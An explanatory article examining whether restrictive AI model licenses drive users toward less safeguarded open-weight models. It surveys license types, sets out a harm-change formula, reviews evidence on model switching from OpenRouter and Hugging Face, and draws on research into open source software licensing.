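# Do restrictive AI model licenses push users toward less safeguarded alternatives?

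## What model licenses restrict, and how a license differs from a safeguard

An AI model license sets the legal terms on which other people may use, change and pass on a model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights", billions of numbers that determine what the model does) anyone can download and run. A user of ChatGPT sends text to OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI can refuse the request, keep a record of it or close the account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware, where the developer normally learns nothing about what they do with it, and the license is often the only remaining connection between them.

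Some developers release model weights with almost no conditions. Others forbid certain uses, such as harassment or unlicensed medical advice, or limit who may build a business on the model. These are different kinds of restriction, and both are separate from the model's protections. One objection to restrictive licenses is that they do not reduce harm, because people who dislike the terms can switch to a model with looser terms and weaker protections. This objection treats all restrictions as the same and often confuses the license with the protections.

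### The main licenses

A permissive license allows nearly any use, modification and resale. The two most popular, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. The MIT license lets people deal in the work "without restriction" as long as every copy keeps the copyright notice and the permission text. Apache 2.0 adds a patent license, which users lose if they sue someone over patents in the work, and requires anyone who redistributes changed files to mark them as changed. Neither license limits what people can use the work for.

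Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, leave a model open to download but forbid a list of uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, trace the idea to 2018. An early and prominent example is the license for BLOOM, a multilingual language model that the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022. It permits derivatives (models made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another model) but forbids, among other things, using BLOOM to predict whether a person will commit fraud or another crime. BigScience (2022) soon adapted the text into a general license for other projects. RAIL licenses named "OpenRAIL" allow any other use, modification and distribution, provided that anyone who passes the model on includes the same use restrictions.

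Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* restricts both who may use the models and what they may use them for. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate license. The agreement also requires users to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which forbids, among other things, the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", writing malware and posting fake reviews. The policy withholds Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union, though they may still use products that others have built on those models.

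Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover Gemma models earlier than Gemma 4, which has its own license. The terms bind users to a separate list of prohibited uses. Anyone who shares Gemma, or a model made from it, must include those prohibitions "as an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the next user.

Non-commercial licenses restrict making money from a model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, released its M2.7 model in April 2026 under a license that barred all commercial use without its prior written permission, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026), a Chinese-language survey of recent license changes. Two months later, MiniMax loosened the terms for its next model, M3. A commercial product with up to $20 million in annual revenue needed only an attribution and a one-time notice to MiniMax.

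Some licenses have a permissive name but add restrictions. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the Chinese company's Kimi K2 model, repeats the MIT grant and adds a paragraph requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display "Kimi K2". By July 2026, Moonshot had adopted stricter terms for Kimi K3. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the new license is no longer called "modified MIT" and requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

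### Forbidden uses, commercial limits and inherited duties

Most of these conditions are use restrictions, which forbid specific uses; commercial or regional limits, which exclude certain businesses or places; or duties that each user must pass on to the next. Many licenses combine these, but each kind is likely to put off different people.

McDuff and colleagues collected 77 use-restriction clauses from seven licenses and grouped them into 22 forbidden uses. Nearly all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, most addressed privacy, and some had medical or military clauses. Much of this conduct is already illegal, and one of the 22 items is a ban on violating any law. Someone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to be deterred by also breaching a contract. Other clauses may go further than the law. One forbids medical advice from an unaccredited system unless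 a medical professional oversees it or the work is supervised internal research. That clause mostly affects clinics and health start-ups, which have lawyers to advise them and reputations to lose. So use restrictions may well deter careful people more than malicious ones.

Commercial limits affect a different group of users. When the 700-million-user clause appeared in Llama 2, Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. Very few companies have that many users. Kimi K3's threshold is much lower. According to the full text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, the clause applies to any company that sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The $20 million includes revenue unrelated to Kimi. Huxiu points out that the clause therefore covers a cloud company with $10 billion in sales that has only just begun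 to offer K3, but not a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling model access.

Commentators disagree about how many firms this affects. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, called the threshold "comically low" and said almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Huxiu gives a counterexample from the Chinese market, where SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The clause there applies to the big cloud companies and hardly anyone else. Both publications describe the clause as aimed at businesses that host models for others. Moonshot exempts purely internal use from the revenue and display clauses, and instead of a list of forbidden uses, the license has only a general duty to obey the law. Its main restrictions therefore wouldn't apply to a person who runs K3 privately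 to write threatening messages.

Regional limits can have other causes. The license for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Huxiu reports that the company's head of developer relations attributed the American exclusion to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios, and MiniMax cited unsettled regulation for the rest. Organizations in those places can apply for permission.

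Duties to pass on license terms apply to people who modify models or ship products containing them. These duties resemble copyleft, the condition in software licenses such as the GPL that modified versions be shared under the same terms. OpenRAIL and Gemma require less, since a developer may put a derivative under new terms as long as the original prohibitions stay in force. Google's definition of a Gemma derivative includes any model trained on Gemma's output to make it perform similarly, so the duty extends to those models too. McDuff and colleagues warn that a project built on GPL code may be unable to adopt an OpenRAIL license, and that a project mixing several responsible AI licenses will most likely have to follow the strictest set of restrictions. An independent developer may avoid a model for this reason alone, even if they accept all of its use restrictions.

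We can therefore learn little about one kind of license condition from evidence about another. If cloud companies drop a model because of a revenue clause, that doesn't show that a ban on harassment drives harassers away.

### The case for use restrictions and the open source objection

RAIL's designers wanted to give research teams that couldn't afford custom legal agreements an alternative to releasing a model without restrictions or withholding it. McDuff and colleagues present use clauses as a way to share a model while prohibiting the uses its developers fear. They also argue that legislation lags behind the technology, and that the right limits can depend on the particular model. For example, a translation system that makes many errors is harmless for leisure but dangerous for medical or legal documents, a distinction that would be hard to draw in general legislation. The four developers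 they interviewed described the same tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about how others would use it.

Several of the paper's authors helped create these licenses, and the paper openly argues for standardizing them. It documents motives and adoption well but does not measure whether the clauses changed anyone's behavior.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, starts from the user's freedom. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists four freedoms, to use, study, modify and share, all of them without asking the rights holder for permission. Its long-standing definition accordingly rules out licenses that discriminate against any field of activity. A license that forbids military work or medical advice fails that test however sensible the ban may be, and so does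 one that makes large companies ask first. This is an objection of principle, and it would stand even if use restrictions worked perfectly. (The Initiative also expects an open source AI system to come with its training code and with either the training data or a detailed account of it. Many open-weight models under MIT or Apache 2.0 fall short on that count, though their licenses are acceptable.)

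### What counts as a safeguard

A safeguard is a technical or operational barrier to harmful use. A license clause is not a safeguard, because the model runs the same way whether or not the user follows the terms. Any effect the clause has comes from the user's conscience, fear of a lawsuit, or company lawyers.

Developers can put some safeguards into a model's weights. In safety training, a developer trains the model on harmful requests until it tends to refuse them. Every copy of the weights then has this tendency, but a user can weaken or remove it with further training.

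Whoever runs the model as an online service can add other safeguards, such as input and output filters, account monitoring and bans. The developer or a chosen partner usually runs a closed model, while any number of companies may run an open-weight one. On the day Moonshot released the weights of K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Each host can choose its own filters, and a user who runs the model at home can use none.

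A gated download falls between a license and a safeguard. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a developer can require people to log in, give contact details and accept the terms before they get the files. Meta has done this with Llama. A gate can discourage casual visitors, and it gives the developer a list of names, but it can't stop an approved user from copying the files to someone who never accepted the terms.

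Licenses and safeguards overlap in places. Meta forbids Llama 4 users to "circumvent or remove" safety measures, so removing the model's refusals breaches the contract even if it is technically easy. Apache 2.0 has no such rule. Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes someone is violating the terms, and after termination the user must delete every copy. A hosting company could carry out the restriction or deletion, but Google has no evident way to enforce either on a private machine with no internet connection, where it depends on the user to comply.

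Since the license and the safety training are separate decisions, every combination of them exists:

| | Developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests | No such training |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissive license** | Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta, 2026), Apache 2.0 | Mistral 7B base model (Mistral AI, 2023), Apache 2.0 |
| **Restrictive license** | Muse Spark Open (Meta, 2026), Muse Model License | BLOOM (BigScience, 2022), RAIL |

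The left-hand column is more informative because both models come from the same company and appeared about two months apart. Meta released the smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists "standard alignment for refusal of harmful requests". The much larger Muse Spark Open followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a license "with limited commercial terms" that is free for many developers, and additional safety training because the weights are open. Mistral 7B and BLOOM are older base models, trained to continue text but not to refuse requests, even though BLOOM's license forbids a long list of uses.

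The table records only whether a developer did safety training. Measuring how well the refusals hold up requires testing, and four examples are too few to show which combination is most common.

### How common each license is

The most recent broad count is *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, which scanned about 2.9 million models on the site in early 2026. Almost 70 percent had no license. Of the rest, more than two thirds had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which is about a fifth of all models on the site. Apache 2.0 was the most common license, with about two and a half times as many models as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came next.

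Under ordinary copyright rules, publishing a model without a license grants no permissions, though it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. RedMonk compares the lack of model licenses to GitHub, the code-sharing site, where most projects have historically had no license either. Many of the unlicensed models may be experiments that nobody else uses. Still, many people evidently publish models without considering license terms, which is some reason to doubt that licenses matter much to everyone who downloads models.

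The labels also contain errors. RedMonk found models labeled as Apache-licensed whose makers had used Llama to train them, and nobody can grant rights they do not hold. Models with a "modified MIT" license are usually labeled "other", though some may be mislabeled. RedMonk considers "other" correct because it thinks the changes make the license neither MIT nor open source.

The number of models under a license also doesn't measure how much those models are used. RAIL licenses spread quickly after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator under such a license. *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (Keller and Bonato, 2023) put OpenRAIL at 0.5 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 7 percent the following January. McDuff and colleagues found that the wider RAIL family had reached 24 percent by January 2024, second only to Apache, but ranked fourth by downloads.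 They credit the growth to a few well-known releases and the projects derived from them, so much of it probably comes from developers inheriting license terms rather than separately deciding to restrict use.

### The displacement argument

Displacement is the movement of an activity to another model, as opposed to its ending. Huxiu describes the commercial version: every added condition makes a license more costly to use, and developers and hosting companies have somewhere else to go when an MIT-licensed model of similar quality is available. The argument about harm needs more than that. It rests on four premises:

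1. Restrictions deter users. Some people who would otherwise have used a model decide against it because of its license.
2. Deterred users switch. They carry on with the same activity on another model and do not give it up.
3. They switch to less safeguarded models, and not merely to models with looser licenses.
4. The restrictions prevented little harm to begin with.

If the fourth premise is true, restrictions achieve little whether or not anybody switches, and the first three premises are needed only for the stronger claim that restrictions make things worse. If it is false, and a restriction did stop some harmful use, the restriction is still worthwhile unless displacement causes at least as much harm elsewhere. The first three premises also have to hold for the same people. They do not when the user who switches is a hospital software company avoiding a medical clause and the user who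 causes harm is a harasser who never read the license.

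## How to measure switching and its effect on harm

If people stop using a model after its developer tightens the license, they may have moved to another model or given up the activity. Usage totals often don't show which. Economists who study competition between products have terms for these outcomes, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

### Displacement, diversion, expansion and multihoming

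Suppose 100 people use model A when its developer adds restrictions, and 20 of them leave. Twelve take their work to model B, six take it to model C, and two give up the work. Displacement is therefore 18 of the 20 departures. The diversion ratio for an alternative is the share of leavers who switch to it, which is 60 percent for B and 30 percent for C.

B may grow by more than 12 users. Suppose 30 people start using it that month, and 18 of them had never used a language model before. Those 18 are market expansion, meaning use that comes from new activity rather than from a competitor's users. Someone who saw only that A lost 20 users and B gained 30 could easily conclude, wrongly, that everyone who left A went to B.

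Some people use both A and B, which economists call multihoming. When one of them stops using A, the number of B users stays the same even though that person now uses B for more of their work. For these people, measuring how much they use each model makes more sense than counting users.

Diversion ratios also depend on why people left. A price rise drives away people who care about cost, and they probably switch to something cheaper. If a license bans medical advice, it drives away clinics, some of which might prefer a closed model that comes with a contract and a support line. Evidence from price rises is therefore only a rough guide to where users go when a license bans their use.

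### A formula for the change in harm

Suppose *N* people use a model under a permissive license and each causes *h* units of harm, for a total of *Nh*. The developer then restricts the license, with these effects:

- A share *d* of the users are deterred and leave.
- Of those who leave, a share *s* switch to another model, where each causes *r* times as much harm as before. The others stop and cause none.
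- The users who stay cause less harm than before, by a share *c*, because some of them follow the new terms.

The people who switched now cause *Nh* × *dsr* units of harm, and the people who stayed cause *Nh* × (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*). Adding the two, subtracting the original *Nh* and dividing by *Nh* gives the change in harm as a share of what it was before:

*d*(*sr* − 1) − (1 − *d*)*c*

The first part is the effect of users leaving. It is positive, meaning more harm, only when *sr* is greater than 1, so the alternative has to be harmful enough to outweigh the harm avoided when some users gave up. The second part is the reduction in harm among those who stayed. The letters *d*, *s*, *r* and *c* correspond, in order, to the four premises of the displacement argument.

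Suppose a fifth of users leave (*d* = 0.2), 90 percent of them switch to the alternative (*s* = 0.9), the alternative leads to 1.5 times as much harm (*r* = 1.5), and those who stay cause 2 percent less harm (*c* = 0.02). The first part is 0.2 × (1.35 − 1) = 0.07 and the second is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, so the restriction raises harm by 5.4 percent.

The result depends heavily on *r*. With the other numbers held fixed, harm does not change when *r* is 1.2. If the alternative is exactly as harmful as the original (*r* = 1), harm falls by 3.6 percent, even though 90 percent of the leavers switched. A high rate of switching therefore isn't enough to make a restriction counterproductive.

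*r* depends on a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. A less capable model may write worse phishing emails or buggier malware, which would lower *r* even if the model never refuses a request. The formula leaves out the value of harmless work that people abandon, and it compares a restrictive release with a permissive release of the same model. If the developer would otherwise have kept the weights private, as would some of the research teams that RAIL's designers had in mind, the restrictive release should be compared with that instead.

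### Why a few users can decide the result

The formula treats all users alike, but they probably cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users are ordinary people who cause 0.01 units of harm each, mostly by accident, and the other 10 are malicious and cause 10 units each. The ordinary users cause 9.9 units in total, and the malicious users cause 100.

Let the ordinary users respond as in the first example, so that their harm rises by 5.4 percent, or about 0.53 units. The effect on total harm then depends on the other ten people:

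| What the ten malicious users do | Change in their harm | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| All ten ignore the license | 0 | up 0.5% |
| One switches to an equally harmful model; nine stay and cause 2% less harm | down 1.8 units | down 1.2% |
| One switches to a model that leads to 1.5 times the harm; nine stay and cause 2% less | up 3.2 units | up 3.4% |
| One gives up; nine ignore the license | down 10 units | down 8.6% |

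These numbers are also illustrative and would change with a different split between the groups. But whenever a few people cause most of the harm, their behavior determines whether the total goes up or down. The 990 ordinary users do the same thing in every row.

This makes averages across all users misleading. In the first row, 198 of the 1,000 users leave, and putting the averages for all users into the formula gives a rise of about 5.3 percent. The true figure is 0.5 percent, because nearly all the users who leave cause little harm. A researcher would need to estimate *d*, *s*, *r* and *c* separately for each group, or weight every user by the harm they cause, but marketplace and download data are neither separated by group nor weighted by harm.

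### How readily users switch between models

Much of the research on switching uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers a single interface to hundreds of models. The company publishes the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that each model processes per day. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the underlying records. For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the chosen model, the token count and some technical details. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts or answers, and a classifier sorted only about 0.25 percent of them by topic. Researchers can use records like these to see that use moved from one model to another, but they can't tell whether anybody used either model for harassment.

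In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter's public data on 249 models from January to April 2025 to examine how use of existing models changes when a new one is released. The study focused on the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each release, Fradkin chose likely competitors and plotted their daily use around the launch. If a new model takes users from an old one, use of the old model should drop as use of the new one rises.

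Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from another model, but only within Anthropic's own range. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any of the models it was compared with, and use of those models didn't decline. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without an obvious loss elsewhere, though developers were at first using a free version with usage limits. Fradkin interprets both Google releases as market expansion.

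This method, an interrupted time series, assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time and that the release did not draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone who had been using a competitor directly and came to OpenRouter to try Gemini would look like a new user. OpenRouter also grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in three months, so a model could lose customers to a rival and still show steady or rising use. "Market expansion" on OpenRouter may therefore include a good deal of switching.

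*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) superseded this preliminary study. It extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and added company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The later Claude 4 Sonnet also took its users mainly from its predecessor. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share of OpenRouter within a week, helped by free access in a popular coding app, while other leading models continued on their earlier trends. On Azure, by contrast, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell steeply when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. There doesn't seem to be one general rate of switching that we could use in the formula for *s*.

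Demirer and colleagues also estimated how users respond to price. Comparing prices across models is unreliable because better models usually cost more, so they compared companies that host the same open model. A 1 percent higher price was associated with about 1.1 percent fewer tokens. Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's routing software, which uses price to help choose a host when the user hasn't picked one. Changing hosts is also much easier than changing models, since the weights are identical and the user's prompts should work as before. People are probably slower to leave a model over its price, and perhaps over its license too.

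Differences between models also discourage users from switching. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models kept most of the use even though open models with similar benchmark scores cost roughly 90 percent less. Nagle and Yue (2025) similarly found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens despite costing six times as much on average. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that Nagle and Yue's data cover May to September 2025 and that open models typically reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance.

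The 80 percent figure needs caution because other estimates differ. Demirer and colleagues, using the same marketplace, put the open share at 45 percent in August 2025 and 25 percent that December, and Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third in late 2025. Differences in the treatment of free use, or in which models count as open, might explain part of the gap. The open share on OpenRouter has also grown a great deal since then, so all of these figures describe only the 2025 market.

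*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) suggests that teams pay six times as much for closed models because they have built their workflows around a particular model, trust established brands, don't know about the latest open models, or want contractual assurances that open models may lack. Nagle is an adviser to the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software. The paper doesn't measure how much each reason matters, but the first is plausible for any change of model because prompts, tests and connected software all need adjusting.

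This inertia mostly affects *d*. If people don't change models for a large saving, they probably won't change because of a clause they may not have read. However, a company lawyer can rule out a model completely, which a high price rarely does. The inertia is less relevant to *s*, because people who have decided to leave have already accepted the effort of changing, and their choice then depends on whether they have a suitable alternative.

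*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University (Lisk, 2026), offers some evidence about where users go when they leave a model. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models, and estimated how the use of each responded when another's price changed. When a product became more expensive, the percentage increase in use was about 15 times as large for other products of the same type, open or closed, as for products of the other type. If people who leave a model over its license behave similarly, they will tend to choose another open-weight model over a closed one. They can run an open-weight model without a host's filters or account monitoring, so this tendency would matter for *r*.

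The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends on an assumption about how much use happens outside OpenRouter, and the statistical model breaks down when Lisk assumes a large enough outside market. Closed models also had several times as much use as open ones, so a small percentage gain for them can still mean many users. The open group includes models with both permissive and restrictive licenses, so the thesis can't show whether people move from one to the other.

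Multihoming, or using more than one model, should make switching easier, since someone who already uses a second model can use it more. Fradkin found that four popular OpenRouter apps all sent requests to a mix of models, but each app serves many people, who may each use only one. Demirer and colleagues' study uses Azure data that follow individual firms. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month grew from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave more than 90 percent of their use to a single model, which the researchers take as a sign of experimentation.

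None of these studies isolates the effect of a license. Fradkin lists license terms, speed and reliability among the features that might make people prefer one model to another, but does not settle whether they do. OpenRouter also handles only about 1 percent of spending on access to language models, and its customers are unusual. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data, and Nagle told Eastwood that the site attracts people more willing than most to try open models. OpenRouter has no record of people who run models on their own hardware.

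### What a download count records

Hugging Face download counts cover some of that private use, so researchers rely on them to study open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in a model's folder, called "query files", as a download. By default, the query file is a small configuration file. The count includes HEAD requests, in which a computer requests information about a file without fetching its contents. It leaves out anyone who takes the weights without requesting a query file.

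Repeat requests inflate download totals because Hugging Face's standard figures include repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. Many software teams run automatic tests whenever they change their code, and each run may download a model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small and outdated model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. AI agents now add automated traffic too, which Hugging Face's *agent-usage* dataset tracks monthly. Some people also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular, as AI World points out.

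Caching, by contrast, makes download counts understate use. A company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it for millions of customers. Lambert and Brand (2026) warn in *The ATOM Report* that caching and downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, may hide much of the use of some models. The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different models. Test software tends to use small models, which are quick to download. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly for this reason and partly because it is cheaper to run. If the permissively licensed models in a comparison are smaller on average, they will therefore appear more popular even if the license has no effect on which models people choose.

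The download count on a developer's own page can leave out many of the people using its model, because others re-upload popular models under their own names. Volunteers and software companies compress these models or convert them to formats that run on a laptop, such as GGUF. Longpre and colleagues found that three of these groups accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads of recent models. Hugging Face also counts each GGUF file separately, so a user who copies a whole folder of them registers several downloads.

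The public download totals can even shrink. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user reported that the supposedly cumulative figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had dropped about 10 percent in five days in June 2026. Two Qwen models also lost downloads. A Hugging Face staff member replied that this was a known issue and the team was working on it. A researcher comparing licenses that week might have misread the falling figures as a loss of users.

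Researchers can clean up download data in several ways. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4 percent of downloads. In much of their analysis, they also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old when it was downloaded, because old models continue to receive automated requests long after people have stopped using them. They sometimes credited downloads of a derivative to the model it came from.

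Lambert and Brand worked mostly with public totals for about 1,500 leading language models. They filtered abnormal spikes out of the older data and left converted re-uploads out of their counts of derivatives. To compare models of different sizes, they divided a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, and the tenth-ranked model in its size class had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. This method removes much of small models' advantage.

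Some of these corrections cause problems for a study of licenses. Ignoring models more than a year old would hide the effect of any license change made after a model's first year. Crediting a derivative's downloads to its parent makes sense for measuring a developer's influence, but users may have chosen the derivative because it carries a different license. Reporting the results with and without these corrections would be safer.

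Even a perfect download count would leave the main quantities in the formula unknown. It would show that fewer people downloaded model A and more downloaded model B, but not whether they were the same people, whether they ran the files, or what they did with them. Longpre and colleagues call download figures "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for broad trends. They still consider their cleaned-up download data much more reliable than OpenRouter's figures, which they think reflect a limited choice of models and users. Lambert and Brand find that the two sources mostly agree on trends, but Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27 percent of open-model tokens in their OpenRouter data within about a month of its release, without a comparable number of downloads.

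### A study that would isolate the effect of a license

A convincing study would need a model whose license terms changed while everything else stayed the same. Developers rarely change the terms alone. MiniMax relaxed its terms in 2026 for a new model, M3, and Moonshot AI introduced stricter terms with Kimi K3. A new model is usually better than the old one, costs a different amount to run and gets fresh publicity, so a difference in their popularity can't be attributed to the license.

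Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal way to measure substitution would be to give randomly chosen users access to a model and withhold it from others. This would be difficult to do with licenses, because users who receive a model under Apache 2.0 can legally pass it on to those who didn't. A developer could avoid most of this difficulty by releasing a dozen similar models and assigning their licenses at random. But so few models would give imprecise results, and because the models would be similar, users could choose between them on the basis of the license. This would exaggerate the license's importance compared with a market where the alternatives differ in quality.

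A more realistic option is to wait until a developer relicenses an existing model, then compare its usage with that of similar models whose terms stay the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences study. Suppose a developer drops its use restrictions, and over the next two months the model's weekly users rise by 12 percent while users of the comparison models rise by 9 percent. The license change accounts for about 3 percentage points of the increase if the models would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers can check whether the models grew at similar rates in the months before the change. If they did, that would make the assumption more credible but wouldn't prove it.

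The closest competitors are the most similar to the model whose license changed, but its new users are also likely to come from them. If these competitors lose users because of the change, comparing the model with them exaggerates the effect. The best comparison models would face the same market conditions without being obvious substitutes, such as models of similar age and popularity that do a different kind of task.

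It also matters whether the developer loosens or tightens the terms. Apache 2.0 grants its permissions irrevocably, so if a developer puts stricter terms on weights it has already released under that license, anyone with an old copy can keep using and sharing it under the old terms. The new terms would deter few people because few would have to accept them. Loosening the terms of an existing model gives a cleaner test, although the effect may not be the exact reverse of tightening them. Someone who rejected the model a year ago and built a product on another one won't necessarily switch to it now.

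Comparing totals would give an estimate of *d*. To estimate *s*, researchers would have to follow the same users from one model to another. For an extra fee, Hugging Face gives large organizations a log of each download request for their own models, with a scrambled user ID, the country and the software used. A developer could see from this log whether someone moved between two of its models, but not whether they went to a competitor's. Hugging Face could presumably link the records across developers, so a proper study would probably need its cooperation. Researchers would also have to separate users' own choices from those of hosting companies. If a cloud service adds a model because the model's license has changed, the service's customers may start using it without seeing the terms.

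To estimate *r* and *c*, they would need to measure harm as well as use. For example, they could combine tests of how often each model helps with harmful requests with reports of actual misuse before and after the change. This is the hardest part because the most important users are rare. In the example with 1,000 users, following everyone would give a good estimate of how the 990 ordinary users respond, but the result would still depend on the other ten, some of whom would be trying not to be found. A study of typical size could miss such users entirely. Researchers might do better to start from known cases of misuse and trace which models the people responsible had used, under what license terms, and whether they had tried other models first.

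## What research on open source software licenses predicts

Researchers have studied software licenses for more than twenty years, far longer than AI model licenses have existed. Most of their work compares permissive licenses with copyleft, which they usually call "restrictive". More recently, several companies have changed the licenses of popular open source software to forbid some commercial uses. Those cases are closer to what AI developers do and give some idea of where users and programmers go after a license changes.

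### Why a weaker project offers better terms

*The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2005) models how a software owner chooses a license. The owner wants outside programmers to improve the software and hopes to make money from related products and services.

Under a permissive license, a company can add its own code to the software and sell the result without sharing the source. Lerner and Tirole call this "hijacking". Volunteers may then have to pay for software they helped write, and they can't adapt it to their own needs. Copyleft licenses prevent this by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code. That makes a project more attractive to many volunteers, but makes it harder to earn money by combining the software with proprietary products.

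In the model, *c* stands for how restrictive the license is. If programmers join the project, both sides benefit:

- The licensor gets *a* + *c* + *βπ*(*c*). Here *a* is the project's general appeal and *π*(*c*) is the commercial profit, which falls as the license becomes more restrictive. *β* is the weight the licensor gives to profit.
- The programmers get *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ*(*c*). Here *b* is their own enthusiasm for the project, which the licensor can't know in advance. *α* is the weight they give to profit. It is no larger than *β*, because most of the money is likely to go to the project's leaders.

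The programmers join if their total is at least *U*, the value of spending their time on something else. The licensor chooses the *c* that maximizes the chance that they join times the licensor's own payoff. If even the best choice is worth less than keeping the software proprietary, the licensor doesn't make it open source.

Programmers and the licensor sometimes want the same license. When the programmers want copyleft and the licensor prefers a permissive license, the licensor can choose fairly permissive terms and still get help if the project is attractive enough. A licensor with a less attractive project has to accept terms closer to copyleft.

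An invented example shows why this matters for reading the data. In it, *c* runs from 0 for the most permissive license to 1 for the GPL, *a* is 1, and profit is 2(1 − *c*). The licensor gives profit full weight (*β* = 1), and the programmers ignore it (*α* = 0). The programmers' enthusiasm *b* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. The strong project faces little competition for programmers' time (*U* = 2.5), and the weak one faces more (*U* = 3.5).

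| Project and license | *c* | Chance that programmers join |
|---|---|---|
| Strong project, licensor's best choice | 0.25 | 69% |
| Weak project, same license as the strong one | 0.25 | 44% |
| Weak project, licensor's best choice | 0.75 | 56% |

The more restrictive license helps the weak project, raising the chance from 44 to 56 percent. But someone who saw only the licenses the two licensors chose would see lower participation under the more restrictive one, and might wrongly conclude that copyleft drives programmers away. Lerner and Tirole prove more generally that when a project has to compete harder for programmers, its license becomes more restrictive and participation still falls.

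### The test on SourceForge

Lerner and Tirole tested these ideas on May 2002 data from 38,610 projects on SourceForge, then the leading host for open source software. About 72 percent of the licenses were GPLs. The GPL is copyleft and also bars people from mixing its code with proprietary code. Lerner and Tirole class it as "highly restrictive".

If the model is right, copyleft licenses should be most common in projects that volunteers have the least reason to join. Programmers can impress their peers by working on tools that other programmers use, so those projects should attract volunteers even with permissive licenses. Games and office software offer less of that reward, so they should need copyleft.

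The licenses mostly followed this pattern. A project for ordinary users had a 23 percent higher probability of using only highly restrictive licenses than a project for developers. Software development tools made up 12 percent of the highly restrictive projects and 30 percent of the others. German and Spanish projects, which have fewer potential contributors than English ones, used highly restrictive licenses more often, and projects for commercial operating systems used them less often. Lerner and Tirole also expected programmers to distrust companies that open up their own code, so these companies would have to offer copyleft. The 51 corporate projects did use such licenses more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

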